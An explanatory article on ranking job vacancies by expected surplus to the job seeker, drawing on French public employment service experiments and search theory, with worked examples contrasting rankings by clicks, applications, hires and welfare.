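# Ranking options by expected surplus: from job recommendation to AI assistants

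## Recommending options that someone else must grant

A recommender system is software that scores the options available to a person and shows the highest-scoring ones. Shops use them to suggest products, streaming services to suggest films and songs, and job sites to suggest vacancies. Most of these systems rank options by how likely the person is to click, buy or apply. That rule is sensible for films, but for jobs it doesn't account for the chance that a person who applies won't get the job.

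Working with France Travail, the French public employment service, Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) derived a different rule for job search in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*. The rule ranks vacancies by an expected-surplus index, which is the value to the job seeker of being shown each vacancy. The index depends on both how good the job would be and the chance that an application succeeds.

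### Scores and target variables

Nearly all recommender systems compute a number for each option from a description of the person and a description of the option, sort the options by that number, and show the first few (ten in the French experiments). The sorting is trivial, so systems differ in how they compute the number.

Some systems compute it from rules. France Travail uses an algorithm, based on the commercial product WCC Elise, that compares what a job seeker asked for with what a vacancy offers on each criterion and combines the results mainly through a weighted average. In the simplified copy that Bied and colleagues built for their experiments, occupation and skills each get about a third of the weight, distance a tenth, the wage about 7%, and items such as diplomas, languages and a driving licence about 3% each.

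Other systems learn the score from records of past users. Their engineers pick an outcome in the records, called the target variable, and train a model to predict it. The target variable is usually written only in code, but *360Brew* (2025), which describes a LinkedIn language model for ranking, gives an example in plain English. The input gives a member's profile and past behaviour as text and ends with the question "Will the member apply to the following job". The estimated chance of a yes can then serve as the score.

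A recommendation model's target variable determines which vacancies it ranks highest. A model trained on clicks will favor vacancies that attract clicks, whether or not anyone finds work through them.

### The probability ranking principle

The argument for sorting by predicted response comes from information retrieval, the study of how to find documents in a large collection. Under the probability ranking principle, a system should list documents in order of the probability that each is relevant to the user. If the system estimates those probabilities as well as its data allow, no other order will serve that user better. The textbook chapter *Probabilistic Retrieval* gives the full wording and traces the idea to W. S. Cooper, with an earlier claim by M. E. Maron in 1964.

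To see why the principle works, suppose a user reads the first ten results and gains the same amount from every relevant one. The expected number of relevant results is the sum of the ten probabilities of relevance. If a document outside the ten is more likely to be relevant than one inside, swapping the two raises the sum. So the best ten are the ten most likely to be relevant, and the same reasoning holds for a list of any length.

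Robertson (1977) pointed out in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR* that the principle depends on its assumptions. The main problem he saw is that it treats each document separately from the rest. Two nearly identical articles may both be relevant, but the second adds little for someone who has just read the first. *Probabilistic Retrieval* notes that the proof covers a single query and does not guarantee the best performance across many queries. The principle also assumes that a user who finds a relevant document can have it, which hardly needs stating in a library.

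Films, songs and news articles satisfy this last assumption. Joachims and Su observe in *Rankings for Two-Sided Market Platforms* that customers can consume such items an almost unlimited number of times, and that only the customer has preferences to model. A streaming service can recommend one song to a million people, and all of them can play it without anyone else's approval.

Jobs and homes are scarce, and the person offering them also chooses whom to accept. *Optimizing Rankings for Recommendation in Matching Markets* (Su, Bayoumi and Joachims, 2021) identifies two features of such markets that make the principle fail: both sides must find each other suitable, and neither has time to look at everyone.

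An invented example shows the effect of the first feature. A job seeker would apply for vacancy A with probability 0.6 and for vacancy B with probability 0.4. The employer behind A would respond to her application with probability 0.05, and the employer behind B with probability 0.30. A system that ranks vacancies only by her probability of applying puts A first. But the chance of a match is 0.6 × 0.05, or 3%, for A and 0.4 × 0.30, or 12%, for B. Multiplying the two probabilities corrects the most obvious fault, but it still treats every match as equally valuable. A job seeker who would be much happier in A might reasonably object to ranking B first.

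### From a listing to a job

A job seeker has to go through several stages to get from a recommendation to a job, and most recommendations don't lead to one. First she has to see the listing. Su and colleagues assume that she is less likely to look at listings further down the page. In one version of their model, she always looks at the first job, looks at the second with probability one half, and looks at the third with probability one third. She may then click to read the full advertisement, which takes little effort.

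Next she decides whether to apply. In the model of Bied and colleagues, she already knows her success probability, which is the chance that an attempt succeeds if she makes it. Applying takes effort. If the employer rejects her, she also suffers psychologically and goes back to searching.

Su and colleagues describe each employer as working down a ranked list of applicants and perhaps never reaching the bottom, so an applicant's chances shrink as higher-ranked rivals apply. This problem is called congestion. The job site Indeed says that almost 75% of job seekers never hear back after applying, and that frustration drives them to apply for more and more jobs. The figure appears in Indeed's promotion of its own AI hiring tools, so it deserves some caution.

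In the French experiments, the numbers fell steeply from vacancies shown to clicks, applications and hires. In the first experiment, in March 2022, job seekers whose lists came from the stated-criteria method clicked on 4.2% of the vacancies shown and applied for 0.45%. In the second, in June 2023, the same method led to 0.42 hires per thousand vacancies shown. These figures come from separate samples, so they don't form a single funnel, but they do indicate the orders of magnitude. Roughly, ten thousand listings lead to a few hundred clicks, some tens of applications and a handful of hires.

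When training a model, the later stages provide better evidence of whether a recommendation was useful, but far fewer examples. LinkedIn's engineers faced a mild form of this problem. In *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025) trained their model on whether a member applied, reasoning that people weigh their qualifications, experience and career plans before applying, whereas a click may show only passing interest. Applications were 16 times rarer than skips or clicks in their data, so the team rebalanced the training set to make half of it applications.

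Hires are even rarer, and harder to observe. The French records cover more than 1.1 million search sessions and 516,776 vacancies but only 75,744 hires. The agency can miss hires made outside its own channels, though Bied and colleagues recovered some of these from administrative records of new employment.

Even the plentiful signals are hard to interpret. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, note that click and application rates mix together exposure, preference (willingness on either side), qualification (evidence that a candidate meets the employer's criteria) and the effects of the interface. A job seeker who does not apply may dislike the job, expect a refusal, or never have scrolled far enough to see it.

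Bied and colleagues tabulated the outcomes that various existing systems predict. The rows for public employment services describe systems that economists tested at those services, which may differ from the software the services normally use.

| Setting | What the system predicts | What it recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Indeed | Clicks and applications | Vacancies |
| LinkedIn | Applications and saved jobs | Vacancies |
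| CareerBuilder | Applications | Vacancies |
| Xing (2017 competition) | Impressions and clicks | Vacancies |
| Swedish public employment service | Clicks | Vacancies |
| Danish public employment service | Hires | Occupations |
| Dutch public employment service | Hires | Occupations |
| French public employment service | Hires | Firms |
| Swiss public employment service | Fit with a skills profile | Occupations |

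The commercial sites track only clicks and applications, while most of the economists' trials also track hires. The last column also shows that no system in these rows both recommends individual vacancies and predicts hires. The systems that predict hires recommend only occupations or firms. Sparse data may be part of the reason, since a single vacancy often produces one hire and an occupation produces thousands. For their experiments with France Travail, the researchers had to build a system that does both.

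Predicting hires is also not enough, because a model that learns from hires favours jobs that people get, including some they would rather not have.

### Four limits on acting on a suggestion

A person may be unable to act on a recommendation for several reasons, including an employer's refusal. Four of these reasons need separate treatment because each calls for a different correction to the ranking.

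Employers, landlords and admissions offices can reject applicants, so an attempt succeeds with a probability below one, and often far below. Bied and colleagues estimated a median success probability of 0.02 for the vacancies that best matched job seekers' stated criteria. A ranking that ignores this probability fills up with attractive options that the user is unlikely to get.

Attempts can also use up money, time or morale, and how much they use up is separate from how likely they are to be refused. Viewing a flat takes an afternoon even if the landlord will accept anybody, while a one-click application to a famous company takes almost no time but will almost certainly fail. A lower chance of success does increase the total effort, because if every attempt has the same success probability *p*, a person needs 1/*p* attempts on average for one success. If each application takes two hours,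 getting a job takes four hours of applications on average when the success probability is one half, and a hundred hours when it is one in fifty. The same job may be worth four hours of applications but not a hundred.

A third limit is a ceiling on the number of attempts. An admissions form may have room for five choices, or a job seeker may have one free evening before a deadline. The ceiling matters even when an attempt takes no money or effort, because each attempt takes a place another option could have had. Scoring each option separately is also no longer enough, because the value of one choice depends on the others. Five long shots may each look worthwhile but together leave the applicant with a good chance of getting nothing.

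Finally, the option may not be open to that person at all. A hospital cannot employ an unlicensed applicant as a nurse, however often she applies. Her probability of success is zero, so it makes sense to remove the option from her list.

Recommender systems can easily treat such a bar as a small drawback. In the simplified French formula, lacking a required driving licence lowers a vacancy's score by at most 0.033 on a scale that runs to about one. A driving job could therefore rank near the top for someone who is not allowed to drive. *De-conflating Preference and Qualification* (2026) describes a job recommender, built on language models, that estimates the candidate's preferences and the employer's requirements separately, so the ranking can take eligibility into account.

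A single vacancy can involve all four limits, and so can a flat, a course or a government benefit. People now also look for these through AI assistants. These are systems built on large language models that answer open-ended requests and may act for the user. *Indeed launches job search app in ChatGPT in Australia* (IT Brief Australia, 2026) reports that by April 2026 Indeed offered job search inside ChatGPT in more than 50 countries. The app can tailor suggestions to a user's saved preferences, qualifications and work history, but applications still go mainly through Indeed's site and mobile app. Should an assistant rank its suggestions by their value to the user, as Bied and colleagues propose for vacancies? Could it know enough about the user's chances to do so?

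## How the job-search model values a vacancy

Bied and colleagues added an application stage to a job-search model that economists have used since about 1970, to work out what seeing a vacancy is worth to a job seeker. In the older model, an unemployed person receives job offers and decides which one to accept. In the new one, she comes across vacancies, decides whether to apply for each, and may not get the job.

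### The reservation wage

*Search-Theoretic Models of the Labor Market*, by Rogerson and Wright, gives the standard form of the older model, which McCall, Mortensen and Gronau developed. An unemployed worker receives one wage offer each period, drawn at random from a distribution she knows. If she accepts, she keeps the job permanently. If she declines, she lives on her unemployment income until the next offer. The "wage" can include anything that makes a job attractive, such as its location or prestige, and unemployment income can include the value of free time.

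Her best policy is to accept the first offer above a fixed cut-off, the reservation wage, at which accepting and waiting are worth the same to her. Suppose she has an income of 5 a period while unemployed, each offer has a 90% chance of paying 10 and a 10% chance of paying 20, and income one period away is worth 90% as much to her as income today. Her reservation wage is then about 12.1. She should turn down an offer of 10, even though it is twice her unemployment income, because the chance of getting 20 later makes waiting worth more.

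Her outside option in this example is therefore worth 12.1 a period rather than 5, because it includes the jobs she may still find as well as her current income.

### From offers to applications

In the model of Bied and colleagues, an unemployed person comes across vacancies one at a time, at an average rate of α₀ a month. Each vacancy has a success probability *p* and a utility *U*, which is how good the job would be for her per month. It also has a taste shock ε, the part of the job's appeal that she knows about but that isn't available to the recommender system. For example, she may have heard that the manager is a bully, or her sister may work across the road. The taste shock averages zero, and her full monthly utility from the job would be *U* + ε.

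If the job seeker applies, she loses *k* in time and trouble. With probability *p* she gets the job. Otherwise she loses a further *R* from the distress of rejection and goes back to searching. If she doesn't apply, she keeps searching and loses neither *k* nor *R*.

*V*₀ is the total value to her of being unemployed, counting everything she can expect from then on. Two rates, *r* and *q*, connect this total to monthly amounts. She discounts the future at rate *r*, and jobs end at rate *q*, so a job lasts 1/*q* months on average. Multiplying *V*₀ by *r* gives her outside option in monthly terms, much as multiplying a savings balance by the interest rate gives the income it yields.

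Getting the job improves her life by *U* + ε − *rV*₀ each month for as long as it lasts. After discounting, the total improvement is that monthly amount divided by *r* + *q*. Her expected gain from applying is therefore

p(U + ε − rV₀)/(r + q) − (1 − p)R − k

The terms are easier to compare if all of them are monthly. Multiplying through by *r* + *q* does this, and turns the one-off costs *k* and *R* into k̄ = (r + q)k and R̄ = (r + q)R, which work like monthly instalments over the life of a job. The expected gain becomes

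p(U + ε − rV₀) − (1 − p)R̄ − k̄

Now set the taste shock to zero and find the utility at which this gain is exactly zero. The answer is the reservation utility, the lowest utility at which a vacancy with success probability *p* is worth an application:

U∗(p) = rV₀ − R̄ + (k̄ + R̄)/p

The 1/*p* in the formula is the average number of applications it takes to get one job. Every application costs *k*, and all but the last end in a rejection that costs *R*. The average total cost of getting one job is therefore *k*/*p* + *R*(1/*p* − 1), which equals (*k* + *R*)/*p* − *R*. The job has to make up this cost over time and also match the value of staying unemployed.

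If applications are free and always succeed, both costs drop out and the reservation utility is *rV*₀, the reservation wage of the older model.

At realistic success probabilities, a job seeker may need many applications to find work, so a modest effort for each one can add up to a serious burden. *Designing labor market recommender systems* (Alfonso Naya, Bied and colleagues, 2021) calculates how many applications in a row a French job seeker would need for an even chance of a job. The median was 12 for vacancies with the highest predicted chance of success, and 54 for vacancies that best matched her stated preferences.

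### Surplus and the value of being shown a vacancy

The surplus of a vacancy is its utility minus its reservation utility:

Δ = U − U∗(p)

With this definition, the expected gain from applying simplifies to *p*(Δ + ε). Since *p* is positive, she should apply whenever Δ + ε is positive.

The recommender system has to rank vacancies before she sees them, so it doesn't know ε. It can only average over the values ε might take. When Δ + ε is positive she applies and gains *p*(Δ + ε) in expectation, and when it is negative she moves on and gains nothing. The average of these outcomes is the expected-surplus index, Γ:

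Γ = p × average of max(Δ + ε, 0)

To get a formula that a computer can evaluate quickly, Bied and colleagues assume that ε follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat fatter tails than the normal curve. Its scale, σ, measures how much of a job's appeal escapes the system. With this assumption,

p_a = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

Γ = pσ log(1 + exp(Δ/σ))

Here p_a is the application probability, exp is the exponential function and log is the natural logarithm. The formula for Γ follows from the formula for p_a. If a job's utility rises by a small amount, the job seeker benefits only if she applies and gets the job, so Γ rises by that amount times *p* times p_a. Γ is the sum of these small increases between a surplus so low that she would never apply and the actual surplus, Δ.

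If σ is close to zero, the system has nearly all the information she has. Γ is then close to *p*Δ for a vacancy with a positive Δ and close to zero for any other. As σ grows, the system's estimate of the surplus predicts her opinion less accurately, and vacancies with a negative Δ are more likely to appeal to her.

The index also determines the value of unemployment itself. While searching, she has the utility of her unemployment income, *u*(*b*), and she meets α₀ vacancies a month:

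rV₀ = u(b) + α₀/(r + q) × average Γ over all vacancies

*V*₀ appears on both sides of the equation, because Γ depends on the reservation utility and the reservation utility depends on *V*₀. Exactly one value of *V*₀ satisfies the equation. It plays the same role as the reservation wage of 12.1 in the earlier example, where the lowest wage she would accept also depended on her prospects.

### One vacancy worked through

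In this example, σ = 1, rV₀ − R̄ = 0 and k̄ + R̄ = 0.1. The vacancy has *U* = 0 and *p* = 0.2, so one application in five succeeds. If rejection does not make the job seeker worse off, so that the whole 0.1 is the cost of applying, the job is on average exactly as good for her as staying unemployed.

The reservation utility is 0 + 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. The surplus is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, so on average the job isn't worth applying for. The application probability is 1/(1 + exp(0.5)) ≈ 0.378. The index is 0.2 × log(1 + exp(−0.5)) ≈ 0.2 × 0.474 ≈ 0.095.

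So a vacancy with a negative average surplus has a positive value when the system shows it to her, because she can decline it. About 62% of the time, she sees something she dislikes or nothing special, and she moves on and loses nothing. The other 38% of the time, she sees something good enough to outweigh the negative average, and Δ + ε averages 1.26. Multiplying 0.378 by 1.26 gives 0.474 again. One application in five succeeds, so the vacancy's value is 0.095.

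If she had to apply whatever she saw, the average gain would be *p*Δ, or −0.10. Her freedom not to apply is worth 0.195 for this vacancy, so software that applied for her without asking would need to score vacancies differently.

The value of showing her a vacancy depends partly on whether ε is a real feature of the job. Bied and colleagues assume that it is, so the appeal she sees in the advertisement is still there once she starts work. If ε were only a passing mood, she would still apply 38% of the time, but the jobs she applied for would be no better than the ones she declined. The value of showing her the vacancy would then be 0.2 × 0.378 × (−0.5), or about −0.04. A recommender that relies on people to reject jobs that don't suit them needs them to be reasonably good at it.

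The model also assumes that job seekers lose nothing by looking at a vacancy, so Γ never falls below zero. On a real page, each listing takes some attention and fills a place that another could have had. The vacancy in the worked example should be listed if no vacancy with a higher Γ could take its place.

### Why "utility times probability" is only a loose summary

Γ grows with both utility and the chance of success, but it is not their product. In an earlier paper, the same team (Alfonso Naya and colleagues) did rank vacancies by such a product. They treated each vacancy as a lottery and multiplied the chance of winning, which was the predicted chance of success, by the prize, which was a preference score between zero and one. The score was the weighted share of a job seeker's criteria that the vacancy met. On past data, this ranking matched people's preferences much better than a ranking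 by probability alone, with only a slightly lower success probability. The product did well as a rule of thumb, but it has two faults that Γ corrects.

Utility has no natural zero. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1947 that a person whose choices under uncertainty satisfy four consistency axioms acts as though she were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Her choices don't fix where that function's zero lies, which is a matter of convention, like the zero of a temperature scale in Celsius. But multiplying each vacancy's utility by its success probability can give a different ranking when the zero moves. If vacancy A has utility 4 and success probability 0.2, and vacancy B has utility 1 and success probability 0.5, the products are 0.8 and 0.5, so A comes first. Adding 2 to every utility changes nothing about the jobs, but the products become 1.2 and 1.5, so B comes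 first.

Γ does not have this problem because the surplus measures a job against the outside option. If every utility rises by 2, including the utility of being unemployed, then *rV*₀ also rises by 2 and Δ stays the same. Changing the unit also leaves the ranking unchanged, because doubling all utilities, costs and taste shocks doubles every Γ.

Alfonso Naya and colleagues used a preference score that is zero when a vacancy meets none of the job seeker's criteria. That zero has no particular connection with how she would fare if she kept searching. A vacancy that scores 0.3 might well be worse for her than staying unemployed, but multiplying the score by her chance of getting the job treats it as a gain, and as a larger gain the easier the job is to get.

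The other fault is that the product leaves out the cost of trying. The table below varies only the success probability of the vacancy in the worked example.

| Success probability *p* | Reservation utility | Surplus Δ | Application probability | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.475 | 0.644 |
| 0.50 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.450 | 0.299 |
| 0.20 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.378 | 0.095 |
| 0.10 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.269 | 0.031 |
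| 0.05 | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0.119 | 0.006 |
| 0.02 | 5.0 | −5.0 | 0.007 | 0.0001 |

Since *U* is zero, utility times probability is zero in every row, while Γ falls from 0.644 to nearly zero. Γ also falls proportionally faster at lower success probabilities. Halving the probability from 1 to 0.5 cuts Γ roughly in half, but halving it from 0.1 to 0.05 divides Γ by about five. The application cost hardly matters when the success probability is high, but when it is low, the reservation utility climbs so steeply that she would apply only if her taste shock were extraordinarily large.

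The product is exactly right in one special case, where applications and rejections cost nothing, the system has all the information the job seeker has, and utility is measured relative to the value of her outside option. For any job better than that option, Γ is then *p*(*U* − *rV*₀).

### Why ranking by Γ is optimal for a list of any length

Bied and colleagues describe a recommender system by its score and by the fraction *s* of vacancies that it recommends, always those with the highest scores. Under recommendations, the monthly value of unemployment is

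rV₁ = u(b) + α₁/(r + q) × average Γ over the recommended vacancies

With the system's help, she gets through vacancies at rate α₁, which may be higher than α₀ because a ready-made list saves her some searching. For a given α₁, the score affects her welfare only through the average in the last term, so the best score is the one that maximizes the average Γ of the recommended vacancies.

They prove that ranking by Γ itself achieves this. The proof uses the swapping argument behind the probability ranking principle, with Γ in place of the chance that a document is relevant. If a list contains a vacancy with a Γ of 0.03 and leaves out one with a Γ of 0.095, swapping them raises the total by 0.065. Such improvements remain possible until the list consists of the vacancies with the highest Γ.

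The ranking does not depend on the length of the list, so the same ranking works for a phone screen that shows three vacancies and an email that shows ten.

Swapping works because the value of a list is the sum of the values of its entries. This is true in the model because the job seeker meets vacancies one at a time, and applying for one doesn't stop her from applying for another. When she sees ten vacancies on one page, the sum is only an approximation, since she might be offered two jobs and can take only one. The approximation is good when each application has a few per cent chance of success, because she will seldom get two offers. It fails when she can make only a few applications, because each one then displaces another.

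The same proposition includes a weaker result that matters more in practice, because nobody can compute Γ exactly. An imperfect score still makes job seekers better off than unaided search if vacancies with higher scores have a higher Γ on average and the system doesn't slow down their search. The recommended vacancies then have an above-average Γ, even though some are ranked in the wrong order.

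### What the model assumes

The derivation requires job seekers to know their success probabilities, *p*. A job seeker who misjudges *p* applies for the wrong vacancies, and Γ no longer measures what she gains from seeing them.

The job seeker may also be mistaken about which vacancies exist. Bied and colleagues treat this separately because it does not affect the ranking, only the measured benefit of having a recommender. They split that benefit into the improvement over search by a person who knows the market, and the difference between what unaided search is really worth and what she believed it was worth. The second part is positive if she was too pessimistic about the market and negative if she was too optimistic, so a good recommender could leave an optimistic job seeker with lower expectations than she had before.

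The model doesn't account for competition between applicants. The system makes each person's list separately, as if one person's application didn't reduce anyone else's chances. This is reasonable for an experiment that reaches a small part of the labour market, but much less so for a service that everyone uses.

Bied and colleagues also leave out the welfare of firms and any broader social aims. Employers enter the model only through *p*, the chance that they accept the applicant. If a recommendation brings an employer twenty hopeless applications, Γ does not count the time spent reading them. Bied and colleagues justify this choice by assuming that the public employment service aims to help job seekers.

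Other simplifications are easier to fix. The model assumes that all jobs end at the same rate *q*, so a three-month contract differs from a permanent post only through *U*. It also assumes the same application cost *k* for every vacancy, although some applications take two minutes and others a weekend. The derivation allows *k* to vary between vacancies, so a service with data on the length of each application form could include it in the reservation utility.

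### Job seekers who look ahead

The optimality proof also assumes that job seekers are myopic in a narrow sense. They weigh the future when they decide whether to apply, but they keep the same reservation utility when a recommender starts to bring them better vacancies.

In the model that Rogerson and Wright describe, better offers make waiting more attractive, so a job seeker who looks ahead raises their reservation wage. In the earlier example, it would rise from 12.1 to 14.6 if two offers in ten, rather than one in ten, paid 20.

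In an appendix, Bied and colleagues calculate what this does to the measured benefit of a recommender. The benefit keeps its sign, so a system that helps myopic job seekers also helps those who look ahead. But it is smaller. To a good approximation, the correct figure is the myopic one multiplied by

(r + q)/(r + q + h)

where *h* is the rate at which a myopic job seeker would find work through the recommended vacancies. Suppose that jobs last two years on average and that she discounts the future at 5% a year, so that *r* + *q* is 0.55. If recommendations would bring her one job per year of searching, the multiplier is 0.55/1.55, and the true benefit is about 35% of the myopic figure. At 0.42 hires per thousand vacancies shown, the rate for the stated-criteria method in the second French experiment, ten recommendations a week would bring her a job about 0.22 times a year, and the multiplier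 would be about 0.7.

Looking ahead doesn't harm the job seeker. The myopic calculation compares each job with unemployment as it was before the recommender arrived. The recommender improves her prospects while unemployed, so taking a job improves her situation by less, and the correction accounts for this. Her reservation utility for a job she is certain to get rises by exactly the corrected benefit.

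The best ranking changes as well, because the rise in her standards lowers every vacancy's surplus by the same amount but lowers some indices more than others. People with good prospects should therefore see more ambitious lists. Take a vacancy with *p* = 0.5 and Δ = 0, and another with *p* = 0.2 and Δ = 1.5. With σ = 1, their indices are 0.347 and 0.340, so the job that is easier to get ranks first. If her reservation utility rises by 0.5, the indices become 0.237 and 0.263, and the better job ranks first.

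Nobody knows how large a rise in standards to assume, because the rise depends on how good the recommendations are, and the best recommendations depend on the rise. Bied and colleagues don't solve this circular problem and use the myopic ranking. The error is probably small in their setting, because when application probabilities are very low, as they were in France, a rise in standards reduces every Γ by nearly the same proportion and hardly changes the order.

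Evidence from India suggests that people consider future job offers when deciding what to accept, and that they can misjudge those prospects. *How do Digital Platforms affect Employment and Job Search?* (Kelley, Ksoll and Magruder, 2023) reports a randomised trial with 2,662 graduates of vocational training courses. The researchers registered some graduates with Job Shikari, a platform that advertised jobs by text message, and told them they had been registered. These graduates raised their reservation wages, and a year later they were 9 percentage points less likely to be working than graduates in the control group, although the platform had sent them an average of only 1.6 messages about jobs.

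Another group had priority on the platform and received about 17 more messages each. Their reservation wages fell, and the gap in employment shrank to 4 percentage points. Kelley and colleagues conclude that graduates held out for good offers that never came, and that some lowered their expectations once they saw what the platform offered.

The appendix shows that extra choosiness never turns a benefit into a loss for people who judge their new prospects correctly. The Indian graduates raised their standards in response to a promise, and many went without work while they waited. The French job seekers had less reason to raise theirs, since each experiment sent them a single email with ten vacancies. A permanent service would give people more reason to expect better vacancies and wait for them, especially if its operator advertised it as a way to find a better job.

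## Why clicks, applications and hires give different rankings

Ranking vacancies by Γ requires knowing what each vacancy is worth to the job seeker. No website records that, so most recommender systems use predicted clicks, applications or hires instead. In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023) use the term "inversion problem" for cases where the goal depends on a mental state, such as what a person wants, but the data record only behaviour. The designer then has to infer the mental state from the behaviour, which requires a theory of why people act as they do.

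### People who act against their own aims

Their main example is an imaginary smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks itself. It never runs out of milk, and it orders samples of new foods that the owner turns out to like. But the owner can't resist Doritos, and used to cope by buying only a few small bags. Since he eats whatever is there, the pantry orders larger bags, and then more of them, until he is eating far more than he wants to. This happens because the pantry predicts what he will eat, which is different from what he wants. The manufacturer isn't exploiting him, since it profits only if he likes the pantry in the long run.

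Kleinberg and colleagues define what people want as what they would choose if they chose more deliberately. With more data, the pantry would predict his eating better but still buy too many Doritos. The same article compares behavioural data to sonar. A submarine crew can convert an echo's return time into a distance only because physicists know how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound in water.

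*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022), an earlier paper by three of the same authors, models the problem formally. In the model, each user of a media platform has an impulsive self and a thoughtful self. When an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next item without deciding to. Otherwise, the thoughtful self decides whether to stay on the platform.

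Suppose a user's thoughtful self wants five items on average, each worth 2 to her, and the time each one takes is worth 1 elsewhere. Without an impulsive self, she would watch five items and gain 5. If 80% of items appeal to her impulsive self, she watches another four on average after she has had enough, and her gain falls to 1. If 90% do, she would watch nine extra items on average and lose 4, so her thoughtful self, foreseeing this, stops visiting. A platform that measured only the length of visits would record an improvement when they grew from five items to nine, but would lose the user if the share of such items reached 90%.

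There is some evidence that the problem is worse when people act quickly. Kleinberg and colleagues describe an audit which found that Facebook's algorithm for ordering posts ranked posts lower if they came from friends of another racial or religious group, even though users said in a survey that they valued these posts as much as the others. The algorithm for suggesting new friends, which learns from more deliberate choices, did not show this pattern.

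Other studies have compared what people say they want with what they do. In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues cite research on Netflix users who put highbrow films on their watch lists and then streamed lowbrow ones. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that feeds built from young adults' stated preferences differed from an engagement-maximising feed more than a random feed did. These comparisons don't prove that the stated preferences are the right ones, and Morewedge and colleagues note that people often can't explain what they prefer.

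Applications take more thought than clicks, so they should be less affected by this problem. But even if people never acted on impulse, the vacancies they apply for most often would not always be the ones most worth showing them.

### The gap that remains when everyone is rational

In the model of Bied and colleagues, a job seeker applies whenever her expected gain, *p*(Δ + ε), is positive. An application therefore shows that she expected to gain something, but not how much.

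A large number of applications reveals more, but still not enough. If half of all similar job seekers apply for a vacancy, its surplus must be about zero, and if 90% apply, it must be about 2.2 (with σ = 1). But vacancies with the same surplus can have very different success probabilities. With the costs from the earlier worked example, a vacancy with *U* = 2 and *p* = 0.05 and one with *U* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.5 both have a surplus of zero, so half of the job seekers apply for each. Yet Γ is 0.035 for the first vacancy and 0.347 for the second, ten times as much.

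Better decisions would not close this gap. *Algorithms As a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2025) proposes algorithms that act as "thought partners" and help people make the choices they would make on their most considered judgment. Such an algorithm might help the owner of the pantry, but the job seekers in the model already make considered choices, and their applications still show only that the expected gain was positive.

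Some rules designed to improve welfare also ignore the size of the gain. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) simulates travellers who receive suggestions for outings. One of its rules allows the system to suggest an outing only if the probability that the benefits cover the costs is above a threshold. With a threshold of one half, an outing with a 60% chance of gaining 1 and a 40% chance of losing 10 would qualify, although it loses 3.4 on average. For a vacancy, the corresponding probability is the application probability. The paper also tests a rule that accounts for size by limiting how much worse a suggestion can be than the traveller's best alternative.

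### What each target leaves out

Bied and colleagues split Γ into three factors:

Γ = p × p_a × m(p_a)

The last factor, *m*, is the average value of Δ + ε in the cases where she applies. It measures how much better off she would be if she got the job. With logistic taste shocks and σ = 1,

m(p_a) = −log(1 − p_a)/p_a

This is close to 1 when hardly anyone applies, 1.39 when half do, and 2.56 when 90% do. It grows without limit as p_a approaches 1. A vacancy that nearly everyone applies for must be good enough to outweigh almost any personal objection, so the typical applicant has a lot to gain.

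The table below applies the formula to four vacancies with the same parameters as the earlier worked example (σ = 1, rV₀ − R̄ = 0 and k̄ + R̄ = 0.1). Vacancy B is the one from that example.

| Vacancy | *U* | *p* | Δ | p_a | p_h | *m* | Γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.02 | −2.0 | 0.12 | 0.002 | 1.06 | 0.003 |
| B | 0 | 0.20 | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.076 | 1.26 | 0.095 |
| C | −3 | 0.50 | −3.2 | 0.04 | 0.020 | 1.02 | 0.020 |
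| D | 2 | 0.05 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.025 | 1.39 | 0.035 |

A ranking by utility puts A first because it is the best job of the four, but a job seeker would need 50 applications on average to get it. Each application lowers her utility by 0.1, so 50 would lower it by 5, and the job is only 3 better than her outside option. Seeing A is worth less to her than seeing any of the others.

If the system ranks by success probability, C comes first, since half of its applicants get the job. But only about 4% of job seekers would want to apply.

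D has the highest application probability, so a system trained on applications would put it first. Half of the job seekers would apply for D, and 19 in 20 of them would fail. Slightly fewer would apply for B, but they would be four times as likely to succeed, so B's Γ is 2.7 times D's. B has the highest Γ of the four, although it doesn't come first on utility, success probability or application probability.

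The joint hiring probability, p_h, also puts B first, and in this table it gives exactly the same order as Γ.

Clicks are harder to interpret because the model has no click stage. Suppose a list showed the utility and success probability of every vacancy, and the job seeker had to open the advertisement to discover her taste shock. Opening it would be worth Γ, so she would click whenever Γ exceeded the effort of reading. In that ideal case, clicks would be a better guide than applications. But on a real job site, she usually doesn't know her success probability when she clicks, and clicking is so easy that she may do it without thinking.

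### When predicted hires are good enough

Ranking by p_h leaves out only *m*, so it works well when *m* is nearly the same for every vacancy. With logistic taste shocks, *m* is approximately 1 + p_a/2 when p_a is small. If no vacancy has an application probability above 1%, *m* is between 1 and 1.005, so ranking by p_h can misorder two vacancies only if their joint hiring probabilities are within about half a percent of each other. With application probabilities of up to 10%, the margin is about 5%.

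In both French experiments, job seekers applied for fewer than 1% of the vacancies they were shown, and p_h was a very close substitute for Γ.

The substitute can fail when many people apply. Suppose vacancy E has a success probability of 0.10 and an application probability of 0.90, while vacancy F has 0.20 and 0.50. The joint hiring probability is 0.09 for E and 0.10 for F, so a ranking by p_h puts F first. But Γ is 0.230 for E and 0.139 for F, and with the costs used in the table, E has a utility of 3.2 and F has 0.5. Each hire counts equally in the data for a model trained on hires, even though someone who gets E gains 2.56 on average, compared with 1.39 for F.

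Bied and colleagues warn that the gap between rankings based on behaviour and rankings based on welfare may be much larger where recommendations strongly affect applications. Recommendations might have such an effect if, for example, a caseworker discussed a short list with each job seeker and encouraged her to apply.

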